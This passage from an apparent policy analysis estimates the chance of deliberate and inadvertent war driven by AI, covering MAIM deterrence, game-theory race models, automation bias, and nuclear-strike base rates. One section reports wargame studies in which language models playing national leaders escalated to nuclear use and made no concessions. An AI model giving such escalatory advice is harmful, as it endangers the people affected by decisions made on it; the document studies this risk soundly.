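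The missing threshold is a serious problem because states cannot respect a line that nobody can identify. Defenders of MAIM can answer that deterrence has often worked with vague lines, since a state that does not know how far it can go may stop early. They can also propose a specific line, such as the point at which AI systems carry out AI research largely by themselves and an intelligence explosion (a self-reinforcing burst of AI progress) becomes possible. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of this process are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents are now so important in AI engineering. If states cross the line gradually, each government can claim that it has not yet crossed. The objection therefore weakens MAIM as a system of deterrence more than it weakens the prediction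 that somebody might strike, since a leader who is frightened enough could strike without an agreed threshold.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that China would probably have time to notice an American breakthrough and respond if AI takes months or years to advance from roughly human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI). A large algorithmic discovery could catch China unawares, but IAPS thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

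But noticing rapid progress is easier than judging what it means. Poor intelligence about where the important work happens lowers s and makes a strike less attractive, but poor intelligence about how far the rival has come can make q look higher or lower than it is. Suppose a leader will strike whenever q appears to exceed 0.36, and the true figure is 0.2. The leader will attack if a report doubles the figure, but not if the report is accurate. The critics are right that weak intelligence ought to restrain leaders, but it will do so only if leaders know it is weak.

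The number of targets matters less than how unevenly the rival spreads its computing power among them. If 300 sites contribute equally to a program and the attacker can hit 60, the strike removes about a fifth of the capacity. With L at 100 and costs at 25, the strike is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to succeed. But if ten sites hold half the capacity that the rival needs to train its best models, and the attacker can destroy all ten, s is about 0.5 and the strike makes sense once q passes 0.5. This assumes that the rival could not rebuild quickly or continue from copies of its models elsewhere. Burdette and Demelash, as Clark quotes them, recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for this reason.

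The remaining dispute is about nuclear weapons, and positions on it do not always match support for or opposition to MAIM. IAPS argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to neutralise the other side's weapons before anyone realised and intervened, and governments can isolate their command systems from outside networks to block cyberattacks. If leaders accept this argument, they have less to fear from a rival's success and less reason to strike. Nuclear weapons also make W enormous. Both effects make a deliberate attack less likely and weaken the threat MAIM relies on.

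### Formal models and exercises

Several game-theory papers from 2025 and 2026 reach alarming conclusions about the race to AGI. Most are about racing or sabotage, so their results need to be adapted before they can inform an estimate of preventive war.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. "Preemption" in the title means deploying first, not attacking. Tan assumes the winner takes nearly everything, the second mover gets close to nothing, and a failed deployment ruins both players, whoever caused it.

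A simplified version shows the main result. Suppose the prize is worth 10, deploying costs 2, and the expected damage from a catastrophe is 50. A player who deploys can expect 10 − 2 − 50 = −42. If that player waits, the rival deploys, and the player suffers the same expected damage without the prize, for a total of −50. Deploying is better by 8. If the expected damage rises to 500, the totals become −492 and −500, and deploying is still better by 8 because the expected damage is the same in both options and cancels out.

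Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, so greater danger does not slow the race. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings do not slow it either, because the prize for winning remains. Tan finds that the region closes if each player is privately liable for twice the damage that player would suffer, or if the loser receives enough of the prize.

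Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a more hopeful result in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, as Tan summarises it, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two analyses differ mainly in what each player expects of the other. Abraham and colleagues study players who have not yet decided whether to race, while Tan assumes that a race is under way and that if one player waits, the rival will deploy anyway.

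Neither model lets a player attack the other, and adding that option would change Tan's result. A strike that stopped the rival's deployment would also remove the rival's contribution to the shared danger, so the catastrophe would no longer cancel out, and the leader would count it in L as a reason to strike. The suicide region is therefore evidence that rivals may keep racing, which makes it more likely that one will someday seem close to a decisive advantage. It is not evidence that the other would respond with force.

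*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, includes attacks in a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, a one-shot game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition less stable. Adding the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, however, can create conditions for cooperation.

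Root's first result follows from the choice of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so if sabotage is the way to defect, both players will sabotage. Critics of MAIM dispute whether real governments face those payoffs. The result on repeated play is more informative, because repetition often helps players cooperate in games of this type by letting each punish the other later. It suggests that a forecaster should not assume that long experience of rivalry will calm the two governments. The equilibrium is mutual sabotage rather than war, so a forecaster would still need to estimate the chance that sabotage escalates into war.

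Exercises with human players can test the assumptions in models. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing an acute crisis for US national or economic security that is also a sign of how AI may transform the world. Such exercises can show which options officials turn to and what information they ask for first, but not how often a rival will seem close to AGI, because the designers decide that in advance. Players also know that nobody will die if they choose badly, so their willingness to strike is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

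Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would go to war over a rival's AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, which keeps q low. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage to stop a rival's program, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

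But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders might run a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Doubts about feasibility and nuclear retaliation will probably last longer than leaders' disbelief in the technology, because officials can quite suddenly stop regarding a technology as science fiction. A forecaster should therefore not assume that today's disbelief will continue to prevent a strike.

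They also warn that an AI race could raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, ends in war. Such a war would count toward the deliberate pathway only if a government attacked to stop the other side's AI program, for instance by cutting off its chips. A war over Taiwan's political status would not count, even if both sides also cared about the chips.

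### Evidence that a government might strike

Leaders' public statements are some evidence of what they believe. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", along with his boast that the United States leads China and everyone else. The first remark implies a high L. The second implies that Washington sees a modest chance of China winning. Neither shows that Trump would use force, since a leader who thinks the race is decisive may just try to develop AI faster. A US congressional commission on China recommended that approach in 2024, when it called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

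Chinese views are harder to judge. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the main goal of China's AI community, as it is of Silicon Valley's, and may never be. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American leaders have less reason to fear a Chinese breakthrough. Chinese leaders who give AGI a low priority may also be less alarmed by an American one, though that could change as they learn more.

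War plans would be better evidence than speeches, but governments keep them secret and plan for many wars they never fight. Outsiders can easily misread even a public call for planning. The CNAS report, for example, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI, but leaves open whether it should intervene at all.

Press accounts made this sound more like a call to attack. Wilkins's article in the online magazine Futurism, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), opens by mocking Stokes for wanting to bomb China's data centres. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, goes further and describes the exercise as a proposal for strikes.

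The CNAS report does discuss strikes as one possibility, and it recommends an exercise to study intervention. Wilkins quotes Stokes's line about bombing data centres with conventional munitions, and a passage on sabotage suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes's warning that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Wilkins also writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, whereas CNAS expressly declines to judge whether AGI will arrive and asks what would follow if it did.

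A forecaster should record all this as one former official's advice to study the question, not as three proposals to attack or as evidence of US policy. It should change an estimate only a little. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that Washington would strike in a crisis at 10 per cent. If a think tank would be 1.2 times as likely to publish such a recommendation if Washington would strike than if it would not, the estimate rises to just under 12 per cent. Discovering that the air force had rehearsed attacks on particular Chinese data centres might be five times as likely if Washington would strike, and would raise the estimate from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent.

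Intelligence collection is ambiguous evidence of plans for a strike because governments need the same information to reassure themselves as to prepare an attack. CNAS recommends better tracking of the inputs to AGI and of performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. That tracking could reassure US officials if it showed that China was behind, or alarm them if it showed that China was ahead. Collecting details of electrical transformers and cooling equipment at individual sites is stronger evidence, since an attacker needs them but an analyst measuring China's progress does not. Stokes has also said that US agencies should begin to assess what intelligence would justify extreme measures. Setting such a standard in advance could prevent a hasty decision, but it could also help supporters of a strike argue for one once the evidence met the standard.

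CNAS also doubts that the arrival of AGI will be a single, observable event, and notes that a state would still have to convert AGI into wealth and power. A government that agreed would see less reason to strike on the day a rival announced success. CNAS advises preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft is an alternative to force, and a leader who expects theft to work will assign L a lower value because the rival's lead would not last.

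The last type of evidence is how vulnerable the targets are, much of which outsiders can observe. Brookings warns that adversaries who want to hurt a rival may take more interest in data centres as AI infrastructure grows. A forecaster can track how much of a country's training capacity sits in its few largest sites, how fast the owners could replace damaged equipment, and whether they keep copies of important models elsewhere. These facts bear directly on s but don't indicate whether anyone wants to attack, so a vulnerable data centre in a country whose rivals feel secure adds little to the risk.

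### An illustrative yearly rate

To combine this pathway with the inadvertent one, a forecaster needs a yearly rate. One way to get it is to multiply three probabilities. The first is the chance in a given year that a rival seems close to a decisive advantage, or close to ending the other side's monopoly. The second is the chance that leaders respond with an open strike, and the third is the chance that major war follows. With illustrative values of 0.04, 0.1 and 0.5, the rate is

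0.04 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.002

or one in 500 per year. The rate leaves out sabotage that grows into an unwanted war, which the forecaster should estimate separately as a hybrid case.

The 0.5 is the forecaster's estimate of the chance of major war, which can differ from the leader's estimate, r, set at 0.1 earlier. With the earlier values for C and W, a leader who also put the chance at 0.5 would face an expected cost of 105 and would never strike for a benefit of at most 100. The leaders who do strike will tend to be those who most underestimate the danger of escalation, so a forecaster should not adopt the attacker's confidence that the war will stay small.

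Splitting the rate into three terms also helps to judge MAIM. If the threat of sabotage works, rivals will seem close to dominance less often (the first term), but governments that have promised to intervene may be more willing to strike when a rival does (the second term). Suppose the second term rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the third stays the same. If the first term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the yearly rate drops from 0.002 to 0.0015. If the first term falls only to 0.03, the yearly rate rises from 0.002 to 0.0045.

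The first term is likely to change most over time. If it rises to 0.2 because a rival appears to be nearing a breakthrough, and the other two terms stay the same, the yearly rate becomes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. Five years at 0.002 followed by five at 0.01 give a ten-year probability of about 5.8 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if the rate stays at 0.002. The true increase could be larger, because evidence that a rival is close to a breakthrough would also make leaders more willing to strike.

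## Estimating the chance that military AI causes a war nobody chose

A deliberate strike depends on what one cabinet decides at one frightening moment. Inadvertent war starts with much smaller events, such as a wrong label on a satellite image or a drone that strays across a border, and nearly all of them end harmlessly. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often such events happen and how often the safeguards against them fail. One way to combine the two is to multiply four numbers:

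dangerous incidents per year × chance that someone misreads one × chance that nobody catches the error in time × chance that the resulting force leads to war

With illustrative values, the yearly rate is

8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004

or one war in 250 years. If reviewers become twice as likely to miss an error, the third factor rises to 0.2 and the rate doubles to 0.008. Over ten years, the probability of war rises from about 3.9 per cent to about 7.7 per cent. These values and those in the other calculations below are illustrative and do not come from data.

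In the strait case, the first three factors cover everything up to A's jamming of B's radars. The fourth covers what follows, including the mistake by B's officers.

Each factor has to be estimated for the incidents that got past the previous one, because the chances of failure tend to rise together in a crisis. Suppose that four of the eight incidents happen in calm periods, when the three chances are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01, and the other four happen in crises, when they are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.09. The simple averages are still 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, but the rate is about 0.0082, twice the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the crises. Estimates based on peacetime error rates will therefore be too low.

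The eight incidents include only those in which military AI played a part, so the chain gives the rate of wars that involve AI, not the risk that AI adds. If human analysts working alone would have misread 8 per cent of the same incidents, the rate without AI would be 0.0032, and AI would add only 0.0008. If they would have misread 15 per cent, AI would be preventing wars, even though some wars still involved it.

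### False alarms and false analysis

AI can create incidents by letting armed forces look at more things. If analysts screen 1,000 ship manifests a year by hand and wrongly flag 1 per cent, they raise 10 false alarms. A system that wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent but screens 100,000 manifests raises 100. Armed forces are also buying more of these systems. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by a Harvard study group, cites an estimate that military spending on AI worldwide doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023.

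The mistakes can also be harder to spot. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI now often produces plausible but false output instead of failing obviously, as happened with the report on the Chinese ship in spring 2026.

How often an AI system errs depends on its task. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Predicting where a missile will land is a puzzle, and AI may do it very well because the answer follows from physics. Whether a rival is bluffing is a mystery because it depends on intentions that nobody can observe directly. A forecaster should therefore expect more errors from a tool used to interpret a military exercise than from one used to count the ships taking part.

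Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that there is no large record of nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system, so its designers would have to use simulated ones. The system might then fail on a real event that looked unlike the simulations. Hackers, possibly from a third country, could also feed it false signals.

AI can prevent misreadings too. Tired, angry and badly trained people make mistakes that software would not, and Horowitz suggests that faster recognition of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think before impact. Mishra and colleagues describe systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. An analyst could also use AI to check a surprising claim against shipping records in seconds, but only if the analyst had thought to doubt it.

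### Whether anyone catches the error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Horowitz cites an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Participants monitored a system, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when other indicators, which were always correct, contradicted it.

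Better software may not solve this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because users see little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right. In the chain, an improvement that halves the second factor to 0.05 but doubles the third to 0.2 leaves the rate at 0.004.

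Military crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their crews trusted a faulty identification. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Ordering officers to be more sceptical of machines could therefore prevent accidents like the Patriot shootdowns but cause others like the *Vincennes* shootdown.

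In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. Compared with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier study, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

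This result is encouraging, but it does not give a value for the third factor. The cadets did better than civilians, but the civilians may have done poorly. The cadets answered a survey that took about 12 minutes, for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. An officer more than a week into a crisis, with a commander waiting for an answer, might behave quite differently. West Point also teaches all its cadets about AI, whereas many serving officers trained before such courses existed. Kahn and colleagues think the training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

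Time matters as much as training. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used Maven Smart System, an AI targeting and data system, in the war with Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. If commanders spend the time saved on checking, the third factor falls, but if they use it to attack more targets, each target gets less scrutiny. A forecaster needs to know which they do and cannot infer it from the software's speed.

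Counting reviewers can also overstate how many errors they will catch. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 per cent of errors. If they work independently, 9 per cent of errors get past both. But if both read the same AI summary and the second misses 90 per cent of what the first missed, 27 per cent get through.

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to go through three stages. At first people trust it too much, then they trust it less than it deserves, often after accidents, and eventually, with experience, their trust matches how well it works. If so, the third factor should be highest in the early years and fall later, although distrust is also risky, since people may ignore a system that correctly identifies a false alarm. The last stage could take a long time to reach because AI companies release new models every few months, and an officer who has learned the weaknesses of one version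 may have to start again with the next.

### Whether force leads to war

The fourth factor depends partly on how machines react to each other. Two patrol drones might each have orders to move closer if the other does, so that a small drift becomes a confrontation before either operator understands what is happening. A similar problem occurred in the stock market on May 6, 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other's sales helped push US share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes, before most of the loss reversed. Exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but no one has the authority to order both sides in a naval confrontation to stop.

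It is also hard to infer a government's intentions from what its uncrewed vehicles do. Horowitz points out that outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a system has, and that a government would struggle to prove that a software error was an accident. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship, China would have to decide whether an officer had ordered it, and an American denial would not help because it would sound the same whether or not it was true.

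Leaders may tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Uncrewed systems may therefore produce more incidents while making each one less likely to lead to war. Counting drone incidents as equivalent to attacks on crewed aircraft would overestimate the risk.

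The SIPRI paper mainly examines how a conventional clash could turn nuclear. Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear war. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A state that used AI to hack such a satellite for an advantage in a conventional fight might convince its rival that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Posen described the same mechanism in 1982, but with bombers rather than software. The rival's reaction would depend on its nuclear posture. Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch within minutes of a warning, while China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. The reaction would also depend on whether one leader can order a launch alone or needs others to agree.

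The table shows how these effects could combine. In every row but the first, new sensors double the number of incidents, and AI sorts them more accurately than before.

| Situation | Incidents | Misread | Not caught | Leads to war | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| More sensors, careful reviewers | 16 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0016 |
| More sensors, trusting reviewers | 16 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0064 |
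| More sensors, trusting reviewers, autonomous responses | 16 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0128 |

The software is equally accurate in the last three rows, but the rate in the last row is eight times the rate in the second. A forecaster who knew only how good a military's AI is could not tell whether the risk had gone up or down.

### Language models in simulated crises

The experiments that get the most attention put language models in charge of a country. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from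 complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne counted tactical nuclear weapons use in 95 per cent of the games, and in 76 per cent a player at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike. The first figure may be too high, because it seems to include every choice above a certain point on the scale, including two that are only threats. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

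All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases happened because the game replaced some actions with more extreme ones to represent malfunctions and unauthorized acts. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and both became full-scale attacks. Only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

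GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. In games without a deadline, its median peak escalation level was equivalent to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, while in games with one it was above the level of threatening to destroy cities. A safety test with no time limit could therefore have been badly misleading about the model's advice in a real emergency. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot be certain that time pressure was the cause.

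The rules may explain some of the aggression. The player who escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a player who gained enough territory won. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn, so a player who launched one alone could win. Gemini deliberately chose nuclear war in a scenario with instructions that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. A cautious human given those instructions might also have struck. The models' refusal to make even small concessions is harder to explain this way, since they had hundreds of chances to make them and some were losing badly.

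Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a simpler design to find out what makes a model favour military action. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played a leader considering an invasion and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. In each of five scenarios, Chupilkin varied seven details, including the likely number of deaths and public opinion. The model answered each of the resulting 640 versions 100 times.

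The average score was about 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Harms such as military deaths or economic damage usually lowered it by 5 to 10 points each, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect of any harm. Results varied greatly between models. The average was 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 2 for GPT-4o, the larger version of the model in the main experiment, so a finding about one model may not apply even to others from the same company.

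Chupilkin's study is also mostly about deliberate rather than inadvertent war. Its question is whether a leader should order an invasion, and its "preemptive war" scenario is preventive in the sense used here because it concerns a country that may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction. One of the seven details was whether the opportunity to act would soon close, which is central to the logic of preventive war. In most scenarios this detail had no clear effect on GPT-4o mini, though it had more effect on the larger models.

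Two studies from 2024 began this line of research, using models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues placed five language models in wargames. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario affected them greatly. SIPRI attributes the comparison with humans to Rivera and colleagues, but Payne and Chupilkin both describe the Rivera study as one of models alone, so readers who count findings could record the same comparison twice.

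Researchers continue to build such tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

### From bad advice to war

When a language model escalates in a game, the result is evidence about the advice it might give, but not about how often radar operators misread a blip or how often their superiors notice the error. Payne says that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, so their tendency to escalate would matter only if an official asked for advice and then followed it.

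Suppose that after a country uses force by mistake, its leaders consult a language model in a fifth of cases and follow its advice in a tenth of those, and that following it raises the chance of war from 0.05 to 0.25. The overall chance of war in these cases, which is the fourth factor, rises only to 0.054, and the yearly rate rises from 0.004 to about 0.0043. If leaders always consulted the model and followed it half the time, the fourth factor would be 0.15 and the yearly rate 0.012. The two calculations differ only in how much leaders rely on the model, which no game between models can measure.

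Some numbers from the games can't be used directly in the chain because they mostly reflect the games' settings. At least one simulated accident happened in 86 per cent of Payne's games, but Payne set the chance of an accident at 5 to 15 per cent for each nuclear-level action. At 10 per cent, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident. The 86 per cent figure is therefore not evidence about real malfunctions.

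The models also badly underestimated their opponent's next move in 6 to 11 per cent of their forecasts, which is close to the illustrative 0.1 for misreading an incident, but only by coincidence. Failing to predict what an opponent will do next is different from failing to recognise what has just happened, and the opponents were other language models.

Games are more useful for finding conditions that make a model's advice worse. If a model becomes much more aggressive when it has a deadline, officials should know that before a crisis. A forecaster who learns that a military has adopted such a model without testing it under time pressure has a reason to raise the fourth factor, though how far to raise it is still guesswork.

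### Whether secure nuclear powers will be more careful

Horowitz predicts that, all else being equal, states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear forces if they are confident in their second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's attack and could be used to retaliate. A government with that confidence can wait when a warning comes in, because it will still be able to respond if the warning turns out to be true. If it instead fears losing everything in the first few minutes, it has more reason to automate its warning system or to arrange for a launch without human approval.

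US policy fits this prediction. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz suggests that, by the same logic, North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting.

Russia is a harder case. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has reportedly been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness compared with the United States, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. That may be right, but it adds a second cause. If either a state's confidence in its arsenal or its dependence on that arsenal can count as the explanation, the theory will fit more cases and be harder to disprove. Horowitz calls the prediction an empirical question that the coming years should help to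 answer.

AI may also erode the confidence on which the argument depends. Drones and image analysis could help to track mobile missile launchers, and undersea sensors could help to find submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will soon put a large arsenal at risk, because an attacker would have to follow all the mobile launchers at once across a big country and hit them before they moved. SIPRI also expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure, but considers smaller ones more vulnerable. It thinks that China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons. If so, China may at present have more reason than the United States to automate. However, President Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

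Confidence in an arsenal does not guarantee more time to think. SIPRI names the two countries with the largest arsenals as the ones ready to launch within minutes of a warning. Even if the United States keeps AI away from its launch decisions, the president could still have very little time to check a false report during a crisis.

Horowitz's argument also covers only part of the pathway. The analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship worked for a country with very secure nuclear forces, but had no reason to think about those forces. Armed forces adopt such tools because they save time in ordinary work. A forecaster can use the argument to lower the estimate for a false nuclear warning between secure powers, but it is a poor reason to lower the estimate for incidents that begin with an intelligence report or a naval patrol.

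### The evidence, and how much of it is secret

Five kinds of record would help to replace the illustrative values with real ones. Outsiders can see only a little of each.

| Evidence | Factors it informs | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Incident logs | Incidents, misreadings | Leaks, and official statements after a collision or shoot-down |
| Error rates of military AI | Misreadings | Tests of similar civilian systems |
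| Deployment rules | Whether anyone catches the error | General policies, but few detailed orders |
| Decision times | Whether anyone catches the error | Occasional claims by officials and journalists |
| Exercise records | The last two factors | Short summaries, sometimes years later |

Governments keep most of the detailed material secret, and nobody outside can put a percentage on it. There may also be less to hide in the nuclear field than one might think. Horowitz writes that militaries have only begun to integrate modern AI there, and that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about the effect on stability. A forecaster with full security clearance might still have to guess several numbers.

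According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements help in judging the risk of an automated launch, but they do not cover the intelligence reports those humans will rely on or specify how long anyone must spend checking a machine's conclusion.

Reports of decision times can also be wrong. Early accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that helps to identify suspected fighters, suggested that its operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the problem was a rule that commanders set and could change, rather than haste, and a forecaster who relied on the early accounts would have adjusted the third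 factor for the wrong reason.

Some checks are possible despite secrecy, because the chain also implies how often smaller failures should occur. With the original values, people misread 0.8 incidents a year and catch 90% of those mistakes, or 0.72 a year. The other 0.08 a year, about one every 12 years, lead to the use of force, but most stop short of war. If one in five of the caught mistakes becomes public, newspapers should report a near miss about once every seven years.

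Three public near misses in two years would therefore suggest that the forecaster set the first two factors too low or underestimated how often these stories leak. They would not show that reviewers were failing, since somebody caught the mistake in each case. To learn about the third factor, the forecaster would need to find errors that nobody caught until shots had been fired, and governments have the strongest reasons to hide those.

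## Finding base rates for each pathway

The illustrative rates of 0.002 a year for deliberate preventive war and 0.004 for inadvertent war rest on invented inputs. To check them against history, a forecaster needs a base rate for each pathway. The forecaster chooses a reference class, counts the events in it and the opportunities for such an event, and then adjusts for how the AI case differs.

Analysts should choose the reference class before they see the counts, because afterwards they can pick whichever class supports the answer they prefer. Opportunities are usually harder to count than events. Two attacks in 70 years imply a high rate per opportunity if hostile governments had 10 chances to attack, and a very low one if they had 1,000.

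### Attacks on nuclear programs

No known attack has aimed to stop a rival's AI program. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres had another motive. The nearest substitute is attacks on nuclear programs. Like AI programs, nuclear programs can shift the balance of power, and a rival can try to destroy them before they succeed.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Three conditions made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the program, and opposed foreign-policy interests. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis of violent conflict on the original data and got the same estimate, about 2.8 times its standard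 error, which rules out an arithmetic error but not a mistake in the data.

The study also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers. A forecaster should not apply this finding to AI-driven conflict, because none of the targets studied could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Kreps counted 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during ongoing wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr. *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) classes only two as peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

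Those two matter most for a model of how wars start, because a raid made during a war cannot have started it, though it may show which targets an enemy values.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in a way that makes it possible to count opportunities too. The table covers nuclear programs in states that did not yet have an arsenal. It lists each pair of countries in which one seriously considered a strike on the other's program outside an existing war, with the recent attacks on Iran added.

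| Possible attacker | Program | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Held back |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Held back |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Held back |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Struck |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Held back |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | Held back |
| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | Held back |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Held back |
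| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Struck |
| Israel | Iran | 2025, 2026 | Struck |
| United States | Iran | 2025, 2026 | Struck |

Before 2025, two of nine pairs (22 per cent) had ended in a strike. Including Iran raises this to four of 11 (36 per cent). Both rates are probably too high, because a government that considers a strike and decides against it may leave no public trace, whereas bombing a reactor is hard to hide.

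The earlier calculation for the deliberate pathway used a 10 per cent chance that leaders would respond to a rival's near-breakthrough with an open strike. That is well below 36 per cent, but leaders who see a threat do not always seriously consider bombing it.

### The attacks on Iran

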